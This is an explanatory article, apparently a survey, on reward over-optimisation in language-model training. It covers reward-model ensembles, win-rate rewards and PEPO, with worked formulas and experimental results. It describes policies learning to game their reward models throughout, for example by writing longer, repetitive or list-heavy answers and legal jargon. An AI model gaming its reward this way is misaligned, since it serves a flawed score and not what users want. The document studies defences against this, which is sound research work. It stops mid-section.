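# Reward-Model Ensembles and Pairwise Win-Rate Rewards as Defences against Over-Optimisation: How Well They Work and What They Cost

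## Reward models, over-optimisation and the costs of a defence

The first stage of training teaches a language model to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually add a second stage in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of image generators do the same with pictures. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Ideally people would do the grading, but training needs far more grades than any team could supply, so a second network, the reward model, learns to predict what people would choose and grades in their place.

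A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, so a policy trained against it for long enough drifts towards outputs that score well for bad reasons, such as longer answers that are no better. The score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

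One family of defences replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of several and combines their scores for each output. Another drops scores and rewards each output by its win rate, the share of the other outputs in its group that it beats. Both need extra computation, and the amount depends on how the reward is calculated and how the policy is trained on it.

### From human choices to a score

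Reward models learn from comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, learned from such pairs for about 33,000 prompts.

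The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training compares these predictions with what people chose. If the labeller picked A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller picked B, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.27, about 1.31, and the training algorithm moves the two scores closer together. After training on many thousands of pairs, the network gives sensible scores to answers no person has seen.

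The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which matters to anyone averaging the scores of two reward models. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

Reward models reproduce human judgement only roughly. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When the researchers split the labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose rankings they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. Much of the shortfall from perfect prediction comes from disagreement among people, but some of it is error that a policy can learn to exploit.

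### Three ways to optimise against the score

The simplest method leaves the policy alone. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward-model score. A larger n means harder optimisation. Researchers express how hard by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For best-of-n the standard formula is

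$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Each further nat takes almost three times as many samples, so the method soon needs a lot of computing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, went up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring those answers took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

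Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method used to train InstructGPT, changes the policy. In each round the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in outputs that did better than expected more likely, and the tokens in outputs that did worse less likely. The difference between the actual and expected result is called the advantage. The expected result comes from a value model, an extra network usually about as large as the policy. PPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in a single round.

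Clipping limits the size of a step but not the length of the journey. For that, Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty, expressly to hold back over-optimisation. The algorithm keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, and at each token it deducts

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{ref}(\text{token})}$$

from the reward, where $\pi$ is the token's probability under the current policy, $\pi_{ref}$ its probability under the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. A token that has become twice as likely as it was at the start costs 0.69β. One that has become half as likely earns the same amount back. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the deduction comes to β times the KL divergence.

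Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, has the policy write a group of outputs for each prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of output i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, the standard deviation 1.87, and the advantages come out at −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The update pushes the policy towards the fourth answer and away from the first two, and the third has no effect. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

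The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question and kept a KL penalty with a β of 0.04, but put it directly in the training objective instead of deducting it from the reward. Some later variants drop the penalty, which removes a restraint on the policy's drift. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, omits it for simplicity and to save memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that dividing by the standard deviation causes reward hacking in image generation because it magnifies tiny differences between nearly equal scores.

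### Measuring the damage with a "gold" model

Before 2022, researchers had often seen over-optimisation but had not carefully measured it, because tracking true quality through a training run takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which is easy to compute at any point.

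The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Two simple curves fit the gold score. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and gold reward set to zero at the start,

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-n}$$

$$R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad\text{for PPO}$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two curves (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so optimising that far gives answers no better than the untrained policy's. The PPO curve declines more gently and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n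 formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on new runs up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the PPO formula must fail close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. With the policy and data held fixed, α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Under PPO, the results could be fitted with a constant α and a β that shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data for four passes instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much data raised it substantially. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one,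 but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Selecting for noise can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but in a simple model it never makes the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Picking the highest-scoring outputs then selects for both quality and lucky noise, in proportion to their variances, so if the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes more generally that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made while optimisation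 steers the policy into the regions where its errors are large and overestimate the reward.

The KL penalty in this experiment worked like early stopping. It halted the policy's drift sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also used their formula to estimate that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times during optimisation adds βd log k to the gold reward. By this estimate, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work that similarly found that retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

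Using a gold model in place of human labellers leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. A proxy may also imitate another network more easily than it would a group of people who disagree. Even so, researchers still use this set-up to compare defences under identical conditions, and over-optimisation remains a problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that law holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of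 the law is less certain than the finding that each additional comparison helps less than the one before.

Real training runs can over-optimise much faster than these curves suggest. In a GRPO run on legal reasoning in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, out of 320 held-out examples, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators late in training, when scores rise but the images develop visual artefacts and oversaturated colours.

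### Pointwise, pairwise and rule-based rewards

The reward models described so far are pointwise. They learn from pairs of outputs, but once trained they score each output on its own.

A pairwise preference model compares two outputs and picks the better one without scoring either. GRPO needs a reward for each output, and one way to get it is the win rate, the fraction of its comparisons that an output wins. If four images win three, two, one and none of their three comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Wang and colleagues argue that picking the better of two similar images is usually more reliable than giving each a well-calibrated score.

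Rule-based rewards come from a program that checks the output, not from a learned judgement of quality. In mathematics, the reward can be as simple as 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). In a GRPO group of four with one correct answer, the advantages are +1.73 for the correct one and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. For images, the rule may be a detector that looks for the requested words in the picture. A rule can still fail to capture the purpose of the task, but it avoids errors in learning from human choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) observes that such rules exist for mathematics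 and coding but not for most other tasks.

### Four ways to count the cost

The compute a defence needs before policy training starts depends on how many reward models must be trained and whether each needs its own pretraining. Coste and colleagues defend ensembles on the ground that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a single larger one.

The second is the number of reward-model calls per training step, where a call is one run of a reward model on one input. For a group of G outputs, a single pointwise model needs G calls, an ensemble of k such models needs kG, and comparing every pair once needs G(G−1)/2. With eight outputs and five models, that makes 8, 40 and 28 calls, so the ensemble needs the most. With DeepSeekMath's 64 outputs, the figures are 64, 320 and 2,016, and pairwise comparison needs by far the most. These counts are not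 exactly comparable, because a pairwise model processes two outputs per call.

Third, a defence can increase memory use. PPO keeps the policy, the frozen reference model and the value model in memory, while GRPO keeps only the policy and the reference model. Both also need memory for reward models, and an ensemble multiplies that amount unless its members share most of their weights.

The last is waiting time, the seconds a training step spends getting its rewards, which need not rise in proportion to the number of calls. Wang and colleagues timed both kinds of reward on groups of eight images. Pointwise scoring took 32 calls and 3 seconds per step, and pairwise comparison took 112 calls and 7 seconds. Pairwise comparison made 3.5 times as many calls but took only 2.3 times as long, because the reward server handled many calls in parallel. The server had four dedicated H800 GPUs, and training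 used another four.

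## Five reward models instead of one: the Cambridge experiment of 2023

A policy trained against one reward model can exploit that model's mistakes unchecked. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons will score most outputs similarly but may make different mistakes, so when one gives an output an inflated score, the other four scores can expose the error. Coste and colleagues, three at Cambridge and one at University College London, tested in 2023 whether this is enough to stop over-optimisation. They rebuilt the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues with open models and added errors to the training labels.

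### Building the ensemble

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. For the reward models, the researchers took Pythia models of three sizes and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. This gave proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one.

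In one version of the data, the researchers then deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pairs, because human labellers disagree about that often. This imitates human error only roughly, since errors scattered evenly over the data favour no particular kind of answer, whereas people's errors may share a bias, for example towards longer answers.

Each ensemble had five reward models trained with the same settings. All five were trained on the full dataset, because reward models trained on less data performed worse. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. The models picked the right answer in 60–75% of held-out comparisons.

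Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to which reward model was safe to optimise against. Among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss, meaning the worst fit to held-out comparisons, did not over-optimise, while others with a lower loss did. A developer who trained five models but had no gold model would not have known which one to keep.

### Three ways to combine five scores

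Write $R_i$ for the score that member i gives an output, and k for the number of members. The simplest rule takes the mean:

$$R_{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, so an output earns a high reward only if every member rates it highly:

$$R_{worst} = \min_i R_i$$

Uncertainty-weighted optimisation starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores:

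$$R_{var} = R_{mean} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - R_{mean})^2$$

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. Here are the three rules applied to three invented outputs, with λ = 0.5:

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 3.3 | 1.30 | 0.7 | 1.004 | 0.80 |
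| C | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.5 | 0.360 | 1.52 |

Four of the five members score A above B, but the fifth gives B a score of 3.3, which lifts B's mean above A's. A policy trained on the mean would therefore learn to produce more outputs like B. The other two rules score A higher, except that B scores higher under the variance penalty when λ is below 0.3.

Four of the five reward models rate output C twice as high as A, but the worst-case rule ranks it below A because the fifth gives it a low score. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can reduce performance, though it needs no tuning.

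The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry score also matters here. Suppose the fifth member's scores were all 5 points lower. Its preferences would be the same, but its score would always be the lowest, so the worst-case reward would be −4.0 for A and −1.7 for B. The one faulty member would determine every comparison. Shifting a member's scores doesn't affect comparisons based on the mean, because it moves every output's mean by the same amount. The other two rules require putting the members' scores on a common scale first. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) does this by subtracting each model's average score and dividing by its spread, both measured on separate data.

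Coste and colleagues took the three rules from earlier work in optimisation and reinforcement learning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the members with low scores, at a charge of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The reward that survives the adversary's best move is

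$$R = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i/\beta}\right)$$

When β is very large, the adversary can barely move, so R is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, R approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, R equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The variance penalty fails as an approximation for output B because B's scores are far from normally distributed. At β = 1, the exact formula gives B a reward of 1.00, level with A, while the variance penalty gives it 0.80. The variance penalty lowers the reward as much for a score far above the mean as for one equally far below it. With λ = 1, B's reward would fall to 0.30, lower than any member's score.

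Hahami and colleagues suggest using the policy's KL coefficient as β, which would leave no λ to tune. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which this suggestion gives λ = 50, but they used λ values such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β and the KL coefficient need not match, and that a hand-tuned λ may compensate for an ensemble whose disagreement is a poor measure of its errors. They also point out that a variance estimated from five numbers has a typical error of about 71%.

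### Best-of-n, with and without wrong labels

The best-of-n tests used the combined score to pick one answer from up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies and correct labels, all three rules ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average of the five members used individually. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gain was about 75% (the abstract gives "up to 70%").

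When the training labels contained errors, the gold score rose and then fell under the mean, as it does with a single model, but it did not fall under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. The comparison without label errors is less informative about this difference, because the researchers found it hard to produce over-optimisation at all with clean labels and only 12,500 samples.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a score with an arbitrary zero. With noisy labels, the answer chosen under the variance penalty had a higher gold score than a single model's choice on 58% of prompts, and the mean did almost as well. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rates rose to 74% for the variance penalty and 72% for the mean. So most of the benefit in best-of-n came from having five models rather than from the rule for combining their scores.

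Afrin and Shihab's test of five existing reward models gave a similar result. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the reward models' combined score determined which answer was picked. The picked answer was correct 10.0% of the time under the mean and 10.8% under both the worst-case rule and a variance-style penalty, a difference well within the margin of error. The best single reward model reached 7.5%. This is weak evidence against the cautious rules, however, because only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, and choosing among 32 answers applies only 2.5 nats of optimisation, far less than the amount at which the mean failed in the Cambridge experiment.

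### PPO still needs a small KL penalty

PPO optimised the reward more strongly. Over 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty produced better final policies than the mean or a single model, but their gold scores still fell from the peak. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably reducing quality.

A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to stop over-optimising. At that strength, doubling a token's probability reduces the reward by 0.14 points, compared with 0.007 at a coefficient of 0.01. The stronger penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, so it missed much of the real improvement as well as the false. The ensemble helped by making a light penalty sufficient. With noisy labels, averaging the five models' rewards gave its best final score at an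 intermediate coefficient of 0.1.

The researchers also tracked the variance among the members' scores for the policy's outputs during training. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which a policy trained on the mean drifts towards outputs that some members overrate and the penalty discourages that drift.

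With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the policy trained with the variance penalty (λ = 0.5) beat those trained on single reward models on 63% of prompts. The choice of rule mattered more than in best-of-n. With the smallest proxies, the mean won 51% of comparisons with single models, about chance, and the variance penalty won 59%. With the largest, the mean won 56% and the variance penalty 63%. The spread across the five single models was 3 to 4 points, so the smaller gaps are less reliable.

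The advantage held when Coste and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels to 35%, varied the amount of training data, and used a proxy nearly as large as the policy. In a run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty, the gold score stayed near its best, and they concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop training early.

The sample answers show that the policies with higher gold scores avoided repetition, which the gold model could detect, but were no more accurate. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single model named the right one and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that it was a major hub. The policies trained on the ensemble's cautious rules wrote more varied text, but they placed the airport 43 miles from the city and 70 miles east of it. The repetitive answer put it 10 miles from the centre, which was much closer to the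 truth.

### How many members, and at what price

Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while four and five gave nearly the same results. Coste and colleagues expected little from going further. Afrin and Shihab's formula for the effective number of members offers a plausible reason:

$$k_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between the members' errors. If ρ is zero, five members count as five independent models. If it is 0.5, four members count as 1.6 and five as 1.67, and no ensemble, however large, can count as more than 2. In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, four reward models counted as about 1.5. None of the three rules removes errors that all the members share, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several real reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent.

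An ensemble of five requires training five reward models and scoring every output with each of them. At the largest best-of-n setting, with 1,000 prompts, the 12.5 million answers need 62.5 million scores. If each member has 44 million parameters, the ensemble has 220 million, which is small compared with the policy's 1.4 billion. If each member has 1.3 billion, the ensemble has 6.5 billion, more than four times as many as the policy.

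Coste and colleagues justify the expense of an ensemble by arguing that pretraining one larger reward model would cost more. This argument applies only when no larger pretrained model is available, and the Cambridge group moved from 44 million to 1.3 billion parameters by picking a bigger model from the Pythia family. When a larger model is available, whether it is cheaper to run that model or several small ones depends on the number and size of the ensemble's members. Ensembles helped at every proxy size, so a developer who can afford it gains from using larger models and an ensemble together.

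Coste and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Their experiment used small models, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion, and only one family of instructions. They called for tests on other data and larger models, and asked whether ensembles would help as much when developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons during training, as they often do in practice.

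### The worst-case rule without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy straight from pairs of answers in which people or a strong model have marked a winner. It rests on a fact about training with a KL penalty: the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{ref}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's reward. Turned round, this means that any policy implies a reward,

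$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{ref}} + \text{constant}$$

with a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the predicted choices match the marked ones. The constant cancels because the formula uses only differences.

DPO over-optimises too. The policy's fit to the training pairs keeps improving while its answers get worse. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to add an ensemble, weakened the training signal from pairs on which the ensemble disagreed, and improved results on a small model, GPT-2 Medium. But measuring disagreement required separate reward models, which DPO was meant to avoid.

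Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, build the ensemble out of policies instead. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into L equal parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO objective. Since each policy implies a reward, the worst-case rule can take the lowest of the L implied rewards for each answer. Substituting that reward into the formula for the best policy cancels $\pi_{ref}$ and, apart from a correction for each member's zero point, leaves

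$$\pi_{out} \propto \min_{\ell}\, \pi_\ell$$

The combined policy gives each answer the lowest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In practice PEPO usually applies the rule token by token. Suppose three members give three candidate tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. The second member's probability of 0.4 for the third token has almost no effect, because the other two members give that token only 0.1.

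The researchers tested PEPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, much larger than the Cambridge models. A 70-billion-parameter model compared their answers with those of the starting model on 805 prompts. Under ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped sharply. Under PEPO it rose and levelled off, provided the ensemble had at least three members for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. At its best epoch PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral. The better of two rival methods for curbing over-optimisation in DPO, which uses a different measure of distance to keep the policy near its starting point, won 70.7% and 82.8%. Each training run used a single random seed, so the reported error margins of 1 to 2 points reflect variation between prompts but not between runs.

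Larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each member learned from a smaller share of the data. Coste and colleagues avoided this by training every member on all the data, but PEPO's theory requires members trained on separate data. The best ensemble size therefore depends on the method. In *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies on a shared network, gains continued up to eight members.

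The title's "provably" refers to a proof that applies only to a finite list of prompts and answers, a narrower setting than the experiments. The proof requires at least $3.5 \log(XA^2/\delta)$ members for X prompts, A possible answers and a failure probability of δ. For one prompt with 20 possible answers and δ = 0.05, that is 32 members, but Barla and colleagues found that three worked best in a toy problem of that size. A language model has a vast number of possible answers, so the case for using two or three members rests on the measured win rates.

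Training takes about as much compute as DPO. The members share one frozen network and differ only in their low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that are each roughly 0.5–1.5% of the model's size. On Llama, four members trained in parallel on four GPUs took 0.90 hours per epoch, compared with 3.61 hours for one model trained on all the data, so the total GPU time was about the same.

The extra computation comes when people use the model, since every token it writes needs a pass through each member. Applying the rule to whole answers is more exact but much slower. The sampler draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree. As training went on, the members agreed less, and acceptance became so rare that the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts. Generating and judging the 805 answers then took about 80 hours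 on an A100 GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training.

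## Separately pretrained reward models and the errors they share: Google's experiment of 2023

The five reward models in the Cambridge experiment all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, the short later stage in which the network learns to predict human choices. All five therefore inherited whatever tendencies the network had acquired in pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested whether an ensemble protects better against over-optimisation when each member is pretrained separately. They also trained the reward models on people's actual choices, whereas the Cambridge group had used labels from a gold model.

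### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

The researchers pretrained T5, a family of open language models from Google, five times at each of three sizes: base (about 250 million parameters), large (about 800 million) and XL (about 3 billion). Each run used a different seed and, because no run got through the training text even once, a different sample of that text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every size and task. Few developers had repeated pretraining on purpose. The main precedent was *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a release of 25 versions of the language model BERT that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data.

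The first two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. For both, the reward models learned from people's choices between pairs of outputs. In the third task, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward measured whether the article supported the summary.

Each ensemble had five members. In a pretrain ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run. In a fine-tune ensemble, the members share one pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, as in the Cambridge experiment.

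### Why equally accurate models pick different winners

Reward models that do equally well on held-out comparisons can still score a trained policy's outputs very differently. Suppose the better summaries in the training data tend to be both more accurate and slightly longer. One network may learn to rely on accuracy and another on length, and both will predict held-out choices well because the two cues go together in that data. Optimisation breaks this link by producing long but inaccurate summaries, which the second network scores highly and the first does not. The training data did not determine which cue was right, a situation statisticians call underspecification.

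When XL reward models scored two Reddit summaries, models from different pretraining runs ranked the same one higher 78% of the time, and models from the same run did so 86% of the time. With 64 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same one 26% and 43% of the time, respectively. Agreement has to fall as the number of summaries grows, so the scores are more informative. A reward model gave an average summary a score of 0.67 and its highest-scoring summary out of 64 a score of 2.88. A second model gave that same summary 2.63 if it came from the same pretraining run and 2.35 if it came from a different one. The apparent gain over an average summary was therefore about a ninth smaller under a model with the same pretraining and about a quarter smaller under a model with different pretraining. The remaining gain may be real quality or an error that all the models make.

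Reward models can keep biases from pretraining even after extensive fine-tuning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reward models from two small open models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical data and settings. They then had the reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. The gap narrowed early in fine-tuning and then held steady. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and in a further test with models based on Alibaba's Qwen, even that many did not close the gap. Two T5 models pretrained with the same recipe but different random seeds should differ less than this, because Llama and Gemma differ in far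 more than their seeds.

### The offset that spoils the minimum and the median

The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry score can differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model can add 3 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtract 7 from the score of every answer to the next without changing any of its predictions. Subtracting the model's overall average does not remove these offsets.

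Suppose three reward models score answers X and Y to the same prompt. Two of them give X a 2 and Y a 1, and the third gives X a 0 and Y a 3. The median score is 2 for X and 1 for Y, so X wins. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores doesn't change its preference, but the medians become 2 for X and 3 for Y, so Y wins. As with the constant shifts in the previous section, this can also change which answer the minimum favours, but not which one the mean favours.

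Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the offset while training the reward models by adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to the Bradley–Terry objective. The penalty grows as the scores for a pair move away from zero, so among offsets that predict the choices equally well, it is lowest for the one that centres the pair on zero. The ensemble members' scores for the same prompt then have roughly the same zero point, so it makes sense to take their minimum or median.

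### What separate pretraining gained

Best-of-n sampling selected the summary with the highest reward out of 64. A T5 model of about 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human preferences, judged how often that summary beat the starting policy's output. The ensembles in this table use the mean of their members' rewards.

| Size of reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
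|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every model size, the fine-tune ensemble scored about two percentage points higher than a single model, and the separately pretrained ensemble scored two to four points higher still. The gains were smaller for helpful replies. With XL models choosing from 32 replies, a single model scored 77.9%, the fine-tune ensemble 80.5% and the separately pretrained ensemble 81.6%.

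The rule for combining the reward models' scores made little difference. With XL pretrain ensembles on summaries, the win rate was 90.0% for the mean, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest models, whose scores are probably the noisiest.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and over-optimisation became visible. The clearest case is summarisation with the large reward models. Cutting the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the fine-tune ensemble, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for the pretrain ensemble. With base-size reward models, separate pretraining only reduced the decline. On helpful replies, halving the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score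 from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretrain ensemble and from 1.03 to −0.35 for the single model.

These scores probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the judge was trained on the same human choices as the reward models and so may share their mistakes. The researchers therefore used a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which was not fine-tuned on that data. Ensembles still beat single models under this judge, but its ratings showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy drifted further. On summaries, the pretrain ensemble was clearly the best in best-of-n. On helpful replies, PaLM 2's ratings showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

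Coste and colleagues had concluded that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues note that their own results are less encouraging. One likely reason is that the label errors in the Cambridge data were random, whereas people's errors share biases that all five members of an ensemble can learn.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

The Google group then looked for unwanted behaviours the trained policies had learned and found five that no ensemble prevented. They counted how often each behaviour appeared as training went on, for policies trained on a single reward model and for policies trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble.

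In the human data on helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list. The share rose to roughly 50% in policies trained individually on three of the five ensemble members, and in the policy trained on the whole ensemble. The reward models had therefore learned to reward lists, although the labellers had shown no preference for them.

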